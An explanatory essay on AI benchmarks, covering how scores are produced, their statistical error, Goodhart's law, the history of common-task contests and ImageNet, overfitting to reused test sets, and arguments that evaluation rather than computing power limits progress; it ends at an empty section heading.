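# Does measurement limit AI progress? Benchmarks, their validity and proposed replacements

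## What does a benchmark score tell us?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut into a solid surface as a reference point for heights. Most AI benchmarks in the news test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some contain school arithmetic or exam questions, and others contain software bugs for the model to fix. Evaluation is the broader term for any way of finding out what a model can do, including experts' attempts to break it and trials with real users.

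Developers improve these models largely by changing something, running tests, and keeping the change if the scores rise. A skill that nobody can measure well is therefore hard to improve on purpose, and some researchers have concluded that evaluation now limits AI progress more than computing power does. Whether these researchers are right depends partly on how people produce a score and how much they can safely infer from it.

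### How a language model learns

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text that developers kept out of training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions.

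The second stage, post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers may first train it to imitate good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a procedure grades it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. The grades can come from people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, they often come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code.

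Bengio and colleagues report that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every answer, so this shift has made progress depend more on being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

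### One question, from prompt to average

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. One of its questions asks for the GDP per capita of the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and offers four answers: about $300, $3,000, $8,000 or $15,000. Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, uses this question to show how testing works in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

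A harness, the software that runs a model through a test, first places a benchmark question in a prompt. The Tülu 3 prompt includes instructions to reason concisely and end with a sentence in a fixed form that gives the letter of the chosen answer in parentheses. The model then writes its response one token at a time, usually choosing among likely tokens with some randomness. Another program searches the response for the closing sentence, extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The harness repeats this for every question, and the score is the average of these values.

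Each step involves a choice that can change the score. A model that works out the right answer but doesn't word its last sentence as expected may get no credit, and Lambert cites a finding that mismatched formatting can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly 0. Some evaluators ignore the written response and check which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. Others give the model several attempts at each question, and may report either the average over attempts or "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 50% but score 97% on pass@5.

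The harness matters even more for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. It supplies their instructions, tools and memory. In one environment of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that people had built for the purpose. On Terminal-Bench 2, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6 to 15 points. Lambert concludes that a score is a property of the whole system, and these results support that conclusion. A reported score of 80% describes a model together with its prompt, tools and time limit.

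### Three uses of a score

Researchers at AI companies use benchmark scores to decide which texts to train on, which settings to use and which version of a model to release. According to Lambert, companies work to raise their results on about 50 priority evaluations. Large models are too expensive to train for every experiment, so researchers often test an idea on small models first. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines this practice with 465 language models and 30 benchmarks. In one of its set-ups, researchers train two small models on different collections of text and use their scores to predict which collection will give the higher score at a larger scale. The prediction is more likely to be right on benchmarks where the differences between models' scores are large compared with the random variation in those scores.

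Reinforcement learning also uses scores as rewards to update the model's weights. A mistake in the scoring procedure does more damage here than in a single test, because training makes the model more likely to give whatever answers the procedure accepts, including wrong ones. Tests and training material also overlap more than they used to. Lambert describes a public hub with more than 2,500 environments (tasks with automatic checks) that developers can use for either purpose.

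Outsiders also use scores to judge what a model can do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks are central to the release and marketing of AI products and increasingly important in law. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and in its accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

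A test has to meet different requirements for each of these uses. A researcher comparing two training runs needs the better model to score higher, and it hardly matters whether the scores are 40% and 45% or 80% and 85%. A hospital or a regulator needs to know what the model will do in practice, which is a much stronger conclusion to draw from the same score. Comparisons between companies' models are even less reliable, because each company uses its own prompts and settings and often keeps them private.

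### The vocabulary of testing

Psychologists developed most of the terms for these problems when they began to test people. A construct is the ability that a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark whose construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the benchmark's designers set grade-school math word problems and count the answers that exactly match the correct ones.

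Reliability is how consistent a score would be if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score.

Benchmarks can become less informative over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that its scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is often 90–95%, because answer keys contain errors. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data, which lets the model recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

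### Random error

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. If the benchmark's designers had happened to write 200 different questions of the same kind, the model might have got 155 right, or 166. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for right-or-wrong questions, where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions:

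$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

The standard error is therefore about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

If a second model scores 77% on a test of the same length, its standard error is about 3.0 points. Both scores vary, so the difference between them varies more than either one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 4.1 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck.

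If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so some of the chance variation in their scores cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the lead still runs from −2.7 to +8.7 points, so the lower-scoring model could be better.

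Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point gap four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That example leaves out the randomness in a model's own answers. When this is included, using values from elsewhere in Miller's work and one answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

Evaluators can average out the randomness in a model's answers by running a test repeatedly. For Olmo 3, Lambert and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions,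 from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score mean generalized accuracy, which is the more uncertain of the two.

These statistical methods are well established, but AI researchers often leave them out. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public ranking of models and finds that a third of the differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

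### When the test measures the wrong thing

Longer tests reduce random error but leave other errors unchanged. Increasing the number of questions from 200 to 20,000 would cut the standard error of an 80% score from 2.8 percentage points to 0.28.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it would handle large, awkward numbers, which have given language models trouble. Adding thousands of questions in the same style would narrow the confidence interval for the model's ability to solve competition problems with convenient numbers, but a developer would need different questions to learn how it handles awkward ones.

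Formatting can have a similar effect. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the same review require a structured output format, which some models have trouble producing. A model that reasons well but formats badly will lose the same marks every time, so its low score is reliable, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model reasons badly. The standard error can't reveal that mistake. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the score, for example from other tests of the same ability or from performance in real work.

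### Goodhart's law

A good measure can also deteriorate because people use it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, which says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

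Hospital waiting times are a well-documented example of a target being gamed. In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target that 95% of patients should be discharged, admitted or transferred from the emergency department within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals. In the worst performer, the share of patients within the limit rose from 55.5% to 97.8% by late 2012. Some of the improvement was real, but gaming increased after those first gains. Nobody independently checked the recorded times, and staff entered departure times that were too early or moved patients to short-stay units shortly before the limit. By 2012 all four hospitals showed a suspicious cluster of stays that ended in the last fifteen minutes before the deadline.

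Developers put similar pressure on a benchmark when they select or train models by its scores, and the scores can become a worse measure of ability even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model on 200 questions, and each version has a true ability of 80%. If their random errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 85% on average. Publishing that score would overstate the model's ability by about five points because of luck. The inflation would be smaller, but still present, if all twenty versions tended to miss the same questions.

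The usual protection is to test on a second set of questions that played no part in the choice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results only from another. It lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Readers of a company's announcement usually cannot check for the equivalent mistake in training because, as Lambert points out, developers do not disclose which public benchmarks they held back and which they tried to improve their scores on.

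## How did benchmarks come to steer AI research?

For the first thirty years of AI, researchers had no agreed way to tell a good method from a bad one. Koch and Peterson (2024) studied this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. They found that the field's founders disagreed about what they were trying to build. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that imitated human reasoning. John McCarthy, at Stanford, relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Computers were too weak for realistic problems, so researchers demonstrated their ideas on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, or on virtual robots that moved virtual blocks. Methods that succeeded on these tasks rarely worked on harder problems. Funding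 fell sharply several times, in periods known as AI winters.

Starting in the late 1950s, a few researchers exchanged data for pattern recognition, and some were in effect competing on it. But the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) dates the regular use of datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s.

### The common task method

The change came largely from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had given AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. In the 1980s, according to Koch and Peterson, it began to pay for work on narrowly defined tasks with clear measures of progress. Speech recognition was one of the first. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) lists TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, among the oldest benchmark datasets.

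The organisers of a contest define a task and a scoring rule, and give every team the same examples to develop its system on. They hold back other examples for the test, and a neutral party scores the entries. Mark Liberman, a language-processing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this the common task method. DARPA often paid the standards agency NIST to collect the data and run the contests. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, adds that DARPA sometimes chose the winners for further grants and contracts.

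Koch and Peterson contrast the common task with the slower way most sciences judge ideas. Researchers usually decide over years whether to build on a result, weighing its novelty, cost, robustness and much else. A common task replaces that process with a single score that is available immediately and that outsiders can understand. The score let DARPA see whether its money was producing better systems, but researchers gave up some of their freedom to decide what counted as better.

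Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different account of these events. In that account, DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI of the time could not outperform "dumb" statistical methods. This result helped cause an AI winter, and interest and funding stayed low for 25 years.

The two approaches did compete. Slides on the history of speech technology from the Saras Institute contrast statistical systems with rule-based ones and list evaluation results from as early as 1986. The evidence for the claim about the winter is much weaker. Quanta's link for the 1987 benchmark leads to Koch and Peterson, who blame the winter on the lack of structured evaluation and present DARPA's benchmarks as the response. Liberman gives a similar account, in which critics such as the engineer John Pierce had discredited speech research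 years earlier and common tasks gave DARPA a defensible way to fund it again.

The dates also fit Liberman's account better. According to the Saras Institute slides, the DARPA–NIST evaluations began between 1984 and 1987, and *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986) collects the proceedings of a DARPA workshop from February 1986. Donoho describes DARPA-funded challenges in speech, face recognition and biometrics that continued through the 1990s and beyond. AI funding did slump in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the benchmarks are better described as moving money from hand-written rules to statistical methods, which grew into modern machine learning.

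### Data, code and a contest

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks machine learning advanced so quickly because researchers combined contests with shared data and shared code. When all three work smoothly, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

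He supports the argument by describing fields that lack one of the three. Researchers who share data and code but have no contest can check each other's work, but have no common score to improve. In the Netflix Challenge, which offered $1 million for better film recommendations, teams shared a dataset and a target but did not have to share their code, so others could not easily build on their methods. In much clinical research the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

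Liberman noticed early on that leaderboards also changed how researchers behaved. Contestants would adjust a model, submit its answers and quickly try again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the progress of modern AI more to this sort of trial and error than to theory, and notes that standard datasets let researchers confirm or reject results quickly.

Donoho's best evidence is that the pattern appeared before the current methods did. Contests repeatedly brought fingerprint, face, iris and voice recognition from poor performance to human level with several older technologies. The biennial CASP contest in predicting protein structures began in 1994 and had brought gradual improvement long before Google DeepMind entered. These cases make it likely that contests speed up research, but they don't show by how much, because computing power grew enormously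 over the same decades and Donoho has no comparable fields that had the computers but no contests.

### ImageNet

The most influential contest, ImageNet, required programs to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. Its organisers collected images from Flickr and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin. Neural networks are models made of layers of simple units whose connections an algorithm adjusts during training. "Deep learning" means using many layers, and AlexNet had eight. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats its result as the widely acknowledged start of the deep learning era. The contest's best score then rose quickly, from 89% in 2013 to 93% in 2014, counting an image as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses.

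The benchmark mattered because many researchers had been sceptical of neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around them. He thinks changing people's minds took a striking result on a test everyone understood, and that without such tests the change might have come many years later.

Benchmarks can create a consensus as well as overturn one. Donoho argues that other methods, some easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have produced a similar jump in 2012. He thinks the money and talent might have followed one of those methods instead if it had won. Koch and Peterson observe that several rival approaches faded quickly around 2014. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because its scores rise reliably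 with more data and computing power. Improving a proven method is safer for researchers than inventing a new one when only a record score earns a prestigious publication.

Donoho's counterfactual remains a conjecture because nobody can test what would have happened with a different winner in 2012. The influence of benchmarks on what researchers do is much clearer. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way of evaluating machine learning models, and researchers now largely have to justify a new algorithm by showing that it beats the best previous score.

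### Why reusing a test should have failed

Statistical theory suggested that this competition would make the tests unreliable. Machine learning relies on the holdout method, in which researchers divide their data into a training set, which they can use however they like, and a test set, which stands in for future cases. A model's test score is a fair estimate of its performance on those cases only if nobody used the test set to build the model.

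Testing many models on the same set is fairly safe if researchers choose all of them beforehand. Some models will be lucky, as in the earlier example of a developer picking the best of twenty versions, but the effect grows slowly. For $k$ models and $n$ right-or-wrong test items, the largest overestimate among the models averages no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this is $\sqrt{6.9/20{,}000} \approx 0.019$, or about 2 percentage points. Testing a million models instead would raise it to only 2.6 points.

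In practice, researchers look at the scores and then decide what to try next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team creates a dependence between its model and the test data as soon as it changes the model in response to a score. The usual guarantee then no longer applies. A model's score can keep rising while its performance on new cases stays the same, which is called adaptive overfitting. In the worst case the error is of the order of

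$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For the same 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, or about 30 points.

A simple trick shows how adaptation can do so much damage. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set will score close to 50%, typically missing it by about 0.4 points. They then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that nearly all 1,000 sets are slightly better than chance on this particular test. Finally, they combine the sets by taking a majority vote on each question. The small advantages add up to a score of about 60%, though the same method would still score 50% on new questions. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, so this 10-point gain is consistent with it.

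Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a method that lets analysts reuse a test set safely. Another standard remedy, registering the whole experiment in advance, would rule out the repeated trial and adjustment that made the contests productive.

Most of machine learning adopted neither. Researchers put popular test sets on the internet, where anyone could use them any number of times. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, often after testing many models. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so $k$ is larger than $n$ and the worst-case formula allows an error of any size.

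According to the theory, benchmarks shouldn't have worked. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the textbook with Recht, addresses this puzzle in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay with the same title as the book, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

### Rebuilding the tests

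In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether models had overfitted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period, and giving human labellers the original instructions. This produced 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, which no existing model could have overfitted. They used these images to test models from about a decade of research.

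Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. When it was allowed five guesses per image, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly equivalent to losing five years of progress. Chance could not explain these drops, since with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most one point either way.

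The order of the models hardly changed, however. AlexNet was 64th of the ImageNet models on both the old test and the new one. The relationship between old and new scores was close to a straight line:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A gain of 5 points on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to a gain of about 8 points on the new one. The newest models had had the most opportunity to overfit, but their accuracy fell the least on the new test. If researchers had mainly learned the quirks of the old test images over years of competition, the later models' gains would have shrunk on new images.

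Recht and colleagues think that the new images were simply harder, and they found a likely reason in how people had selected them. For each ImageNet photograph, they recorded what share of workers agreed that it belonged to its category. They then built three test sets from the same pool of images, with different levels of agreement:

| How the researchers chose the images | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
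|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement on the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets, so a choice that most readers of a paper would never notice changed accuracy by 14 points. This is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks after AlexNet.

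They also give a simple model of how a harder test could lower every score and keep the order. Suppose image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each model has a single level of skill, $s$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, models with skills of 2 and 1 would score 92% and 76%. Raising the average difficulty to 0.5 would lower them to 86% and 64%. Both do worse, the better model still leads, and it loses less. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

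The experiment leaves open the possibility that overfitting lowered every model's new score by the same amount, since that would have produced the same order and slopes. To rule that out, a researcher would need a second test set drawn at the same time and in the same way as the first.

Competitions on the website Kaggle come close to this. Contestants can repeatedly check their progress against one set of held-out data, which determines a public ranking. The organisers use a separate set once, at the end, to decide the winners. Researchers compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is stronger evidence than the rebuilt image tests, because the competitions cover many kinds of data and give contestants a direct incentive to climb the public ranking. It also suggests that Google Research was too pessimistic, at least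 about the typical size of the problem, when it called unreliable leaderboards "a widely observed phenomenon" in such competitions.

### Why the tests survived

Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations. One draws on the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Hardt designed for competitions. It reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best one so far. A cheater who submits random guesses would learn almost nothing from it, because the trick depends on seeing score differences of a fraction of a point. Researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule, since they mostly build on results that clearly improve on earlier ones.

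The other explanation is that researchers try a narrow range of models. The worst case assumes that someone can submit any set of answers, including ones designed to exploit the test. Real contestants submit neural networks trained on the same data with similar algorithms, and these tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand similar models give far fewer chances for a lucky result than a thousand unrelated ones. Recht and colleagues saw many shared errors on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation, but they could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data. Both depend on how people happened to use the tests, so neither guarantees that future tests will stay reliable when reused in the same way.

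Hardt concludes more broadly from these results that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. The order of models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, which in turn predicts their order on many other datasets. The most demanding check used ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that its designers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. For most of this history, researchers used benchmarks to choose between designs, which requires only a reliable ranking.

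Some researchers doubt that even the rankings are stable. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winning method often depends on the choice of test set. The two views conflict less than they seem to. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 21% to 83% on the original test, and a ranking with scores that widely spread is hard to change. Near the top, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them. Small gaps are still a problem on newer tests. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that adjacent entries in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, differed by less than the errors in its tests.

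### What language models changed

The evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from models that learned one task from one shared training set. Language models instead learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what those collections contain. A model may lead a ranking because it was trained on more material like the test, including, in cases of contamination, the test itself. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has prepared better for an exam than a stronger one.

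Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it, which would restore some of the conditions of the ImageNet era. Evaluators can do this freely with models whose weights are public, but they need the developer's cooperation for closed models. Many companies also keep their methods secret, so their contests resemble the Netflix Challenge more than the open exchange that Donoho credits with rapid progress.

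Language models can attempt almost any task, and developers now compare them on collections of many tests. Shared benchmark tasks began as narrow problems with a specific purpose. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) objects to claims of general ability based on such results, arguing that no finite collection of these tasks can represent it.

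Combining tests also creates a problem for rankings. Each test acts like a voter in an election, and adding weak candidates can change the winner. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and an evaluator ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. The evaluator then adds two weaker models. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tests, but between B and A on the third, where A is poor. A's average place becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular collections of tests can reorder the leaders in this way, and that more varied collections are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

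The last difficulty is finding people who can grade the answers. ImageNet's organisers could pay ordinary people to check whether a photograph showed a spaniel, but few people can grade answers that are better than an expert's. Developers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction reduces the number of human judgements needed by no more than half.

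## Why might measurement limit AI progress more than computing power?

Researchers who call evaluation the bottleneck in AI mean different things. Some mean that a model can't learn a task by practice unless something can grade its attempts. Others think developers know how to raise almost any benchmark score but lack benchmarks worth improving on. Still others worry that existing tests will miss abilities no model has shown before. Each claim could be true without the others, and none directly compares measurement with computing power.

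### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Engineers need years to write the software behind Instagram, but a user can soon tell whether the site works. Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

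Wei, who has worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The "law" also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. A verifier can check a solution within seconds.
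3. It can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Its verdicts closely follow the real quality of the solutions.
5. It can rank solutions to the same problem by quality, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where fast, parallel checking allows more adjustments to a model's weights and accurate grades make each adjustment more useful. The argument also depends on some attempts being better than others. If every attempt at a problem fails and scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. A verifier that meets the fifth condition can help by giving higher scores to the attempts that came closest.

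Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. A program can measure the large hexagon and check whether the small ones fit inside it, so the problem meets all five conditions. It doesn't matter if the system learns nothing that helps with other problems, because the goal is only a good answer to this one.

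Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar argument, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), about how far an AI can "practice" a task. To practise, it must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. The need to start afresh isn't on Wei's list, and it rules out practice on a good deal of real work, such as a salesperson's first meeting with a customer, which can't be repeated.

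Verifier's law is less precise than the word "law" suggests, because Wei gives no units for ease or verifiability. In another version of the essay, Wei adds that the principle does not cover how long AI will take to solve a problem. AI might solve one checkable problem next month and another only after a decade and a thousand times as much computation. The law is therefore mainly about which tasks AI can master, given enough attempts. Attempts require computing power, so measurement is the tighter limit only where a lab has spare chips but no good verifier.

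Measurement may often limit AI progress more than computing power does. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier, and describes software that directs a model to write the missing ones. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, these verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting a wrong solution is probably the worse mistake in training, because rejecting a correct one mostly just wastes an attempt.

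Some tasks can't meet the first condition however much work people put into the verifier. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people disagree about the right answer, no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate. If 30% of readers prefer one ending to a story and 70% prefer the other, any single verdict will be wrong for some of them. This disagreement adds noise to rewards based on human preferences.

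With a perfect verifier, people would still have to decide what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, counts this effort separately. Automatic checking reduces the time people spend reviewing and correcting a model's output, but not the time they spend specifying the parts of a task that are new.

### Choosing what to measure

Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) is about this decision for the whole field. Yao, who has worked on AI agents at OpenAI, argues that researchers now have a general recipe for solving tasks: pretraining on language, large amounts of data and computing power, and letting a model reason in words before it acts. A researcher's new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model might improve them by 30% without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks help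 little, because the recipe solves those too, and increasingly quickly.

When Yao wrote, AI had outscored most people on university entrance and bar exams, but with little visible effect on economic output. Yao calls this the utility problem and suggests that it arises because tests differ from real work in basic ways. In a typical benchmark, an agent receives one complete instruction, works alone and gets a score at the end. Real customers usually exchange several messages with customer service before a problem is settled.

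Benchmarks also usually treat each task as independent and average the results. A software engineer at Google gets better at fixing a codebase as she becomes familiar with it, but a benchmark that starts every task from scratch cannot measure whether a model improves in the same way. So researchers who build better long-term memory for models have no good way to show that it helps. Yao concludes that evaluation has become more important than training, and that researchers should invent tests that break these assumptions.

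This conclusion depends on the recipe being as general as Yao believes. If the recipe failed on important tasks even when developers had good tests for them, researchers would still need new training methods. The utility problem could also arise because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, which better benchmarks would do little to speed up. Yao is tentative about the cause, writing only that it "might be deceptively simple". His argument is about where researchers should put their effort, and a lab that accepts it could still want more computing power, which is part of the recipe.

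Good tests might be scarce partly because researchers have earned far more recognition for beating benchmarks than for building them, even though benchmarks may have steered the field. Yao illustrates this with citation counts. The ImageNet paper has less than a third as many citations as the paper on AlexNet, the model that won the ImageNet contest. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, first showed strong results on a translation benchmark called WMT'14. The report on that benchmark has about 1,300 citations, while the Transformer paper has more than 160,000.

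Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means making changes to a model and keeping those that raise a score. Lambert doesn't think this is cheap, but argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best current models. More money and chips help with raising scores.

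Lambert's claim is narrower than Yao's because it requires only that developers can raise most scores they choose to work on, and that their choice affects what the resulting model is good for. It doesn't require that one recipe can solve nearly everything. Wei's essay *Successful language model evals* likewise describes choosing which evaluation to optimise as a key job of a research team's leader.

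### Abilities that existing tests miss

In May 2026 Lun Wang argued that tests built for current models will miss new kinds of ability, because people choose tasks that current models sometimes fail and write scoring rules for the behaviour they expect to see. A future model may be better in a way that doesn't affect its scores on those tasks. Yao's software engineer is an example, because a model that learned from experience would get no extra credit on a benchmark that erased its memory between tasks.

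Harder questions would not solve this problem. They can show that a model is better at something the benchmark already tests, but people can write a test for a new ability only after they have thought of it or noticed it in use.

It is less clear whether such blind spots slow progress. A model can acquire an unmeasured ability as a side effect of training on something else, and its users may notice before any benchmark measures it. The argument is stronger as a claim that blind spots limit developers' control over progress. Developers who can't detect an ability can't tell which of their changes strengthened it, and may discard a useful change because the scores stayed flat.

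### Selecting from noisy results

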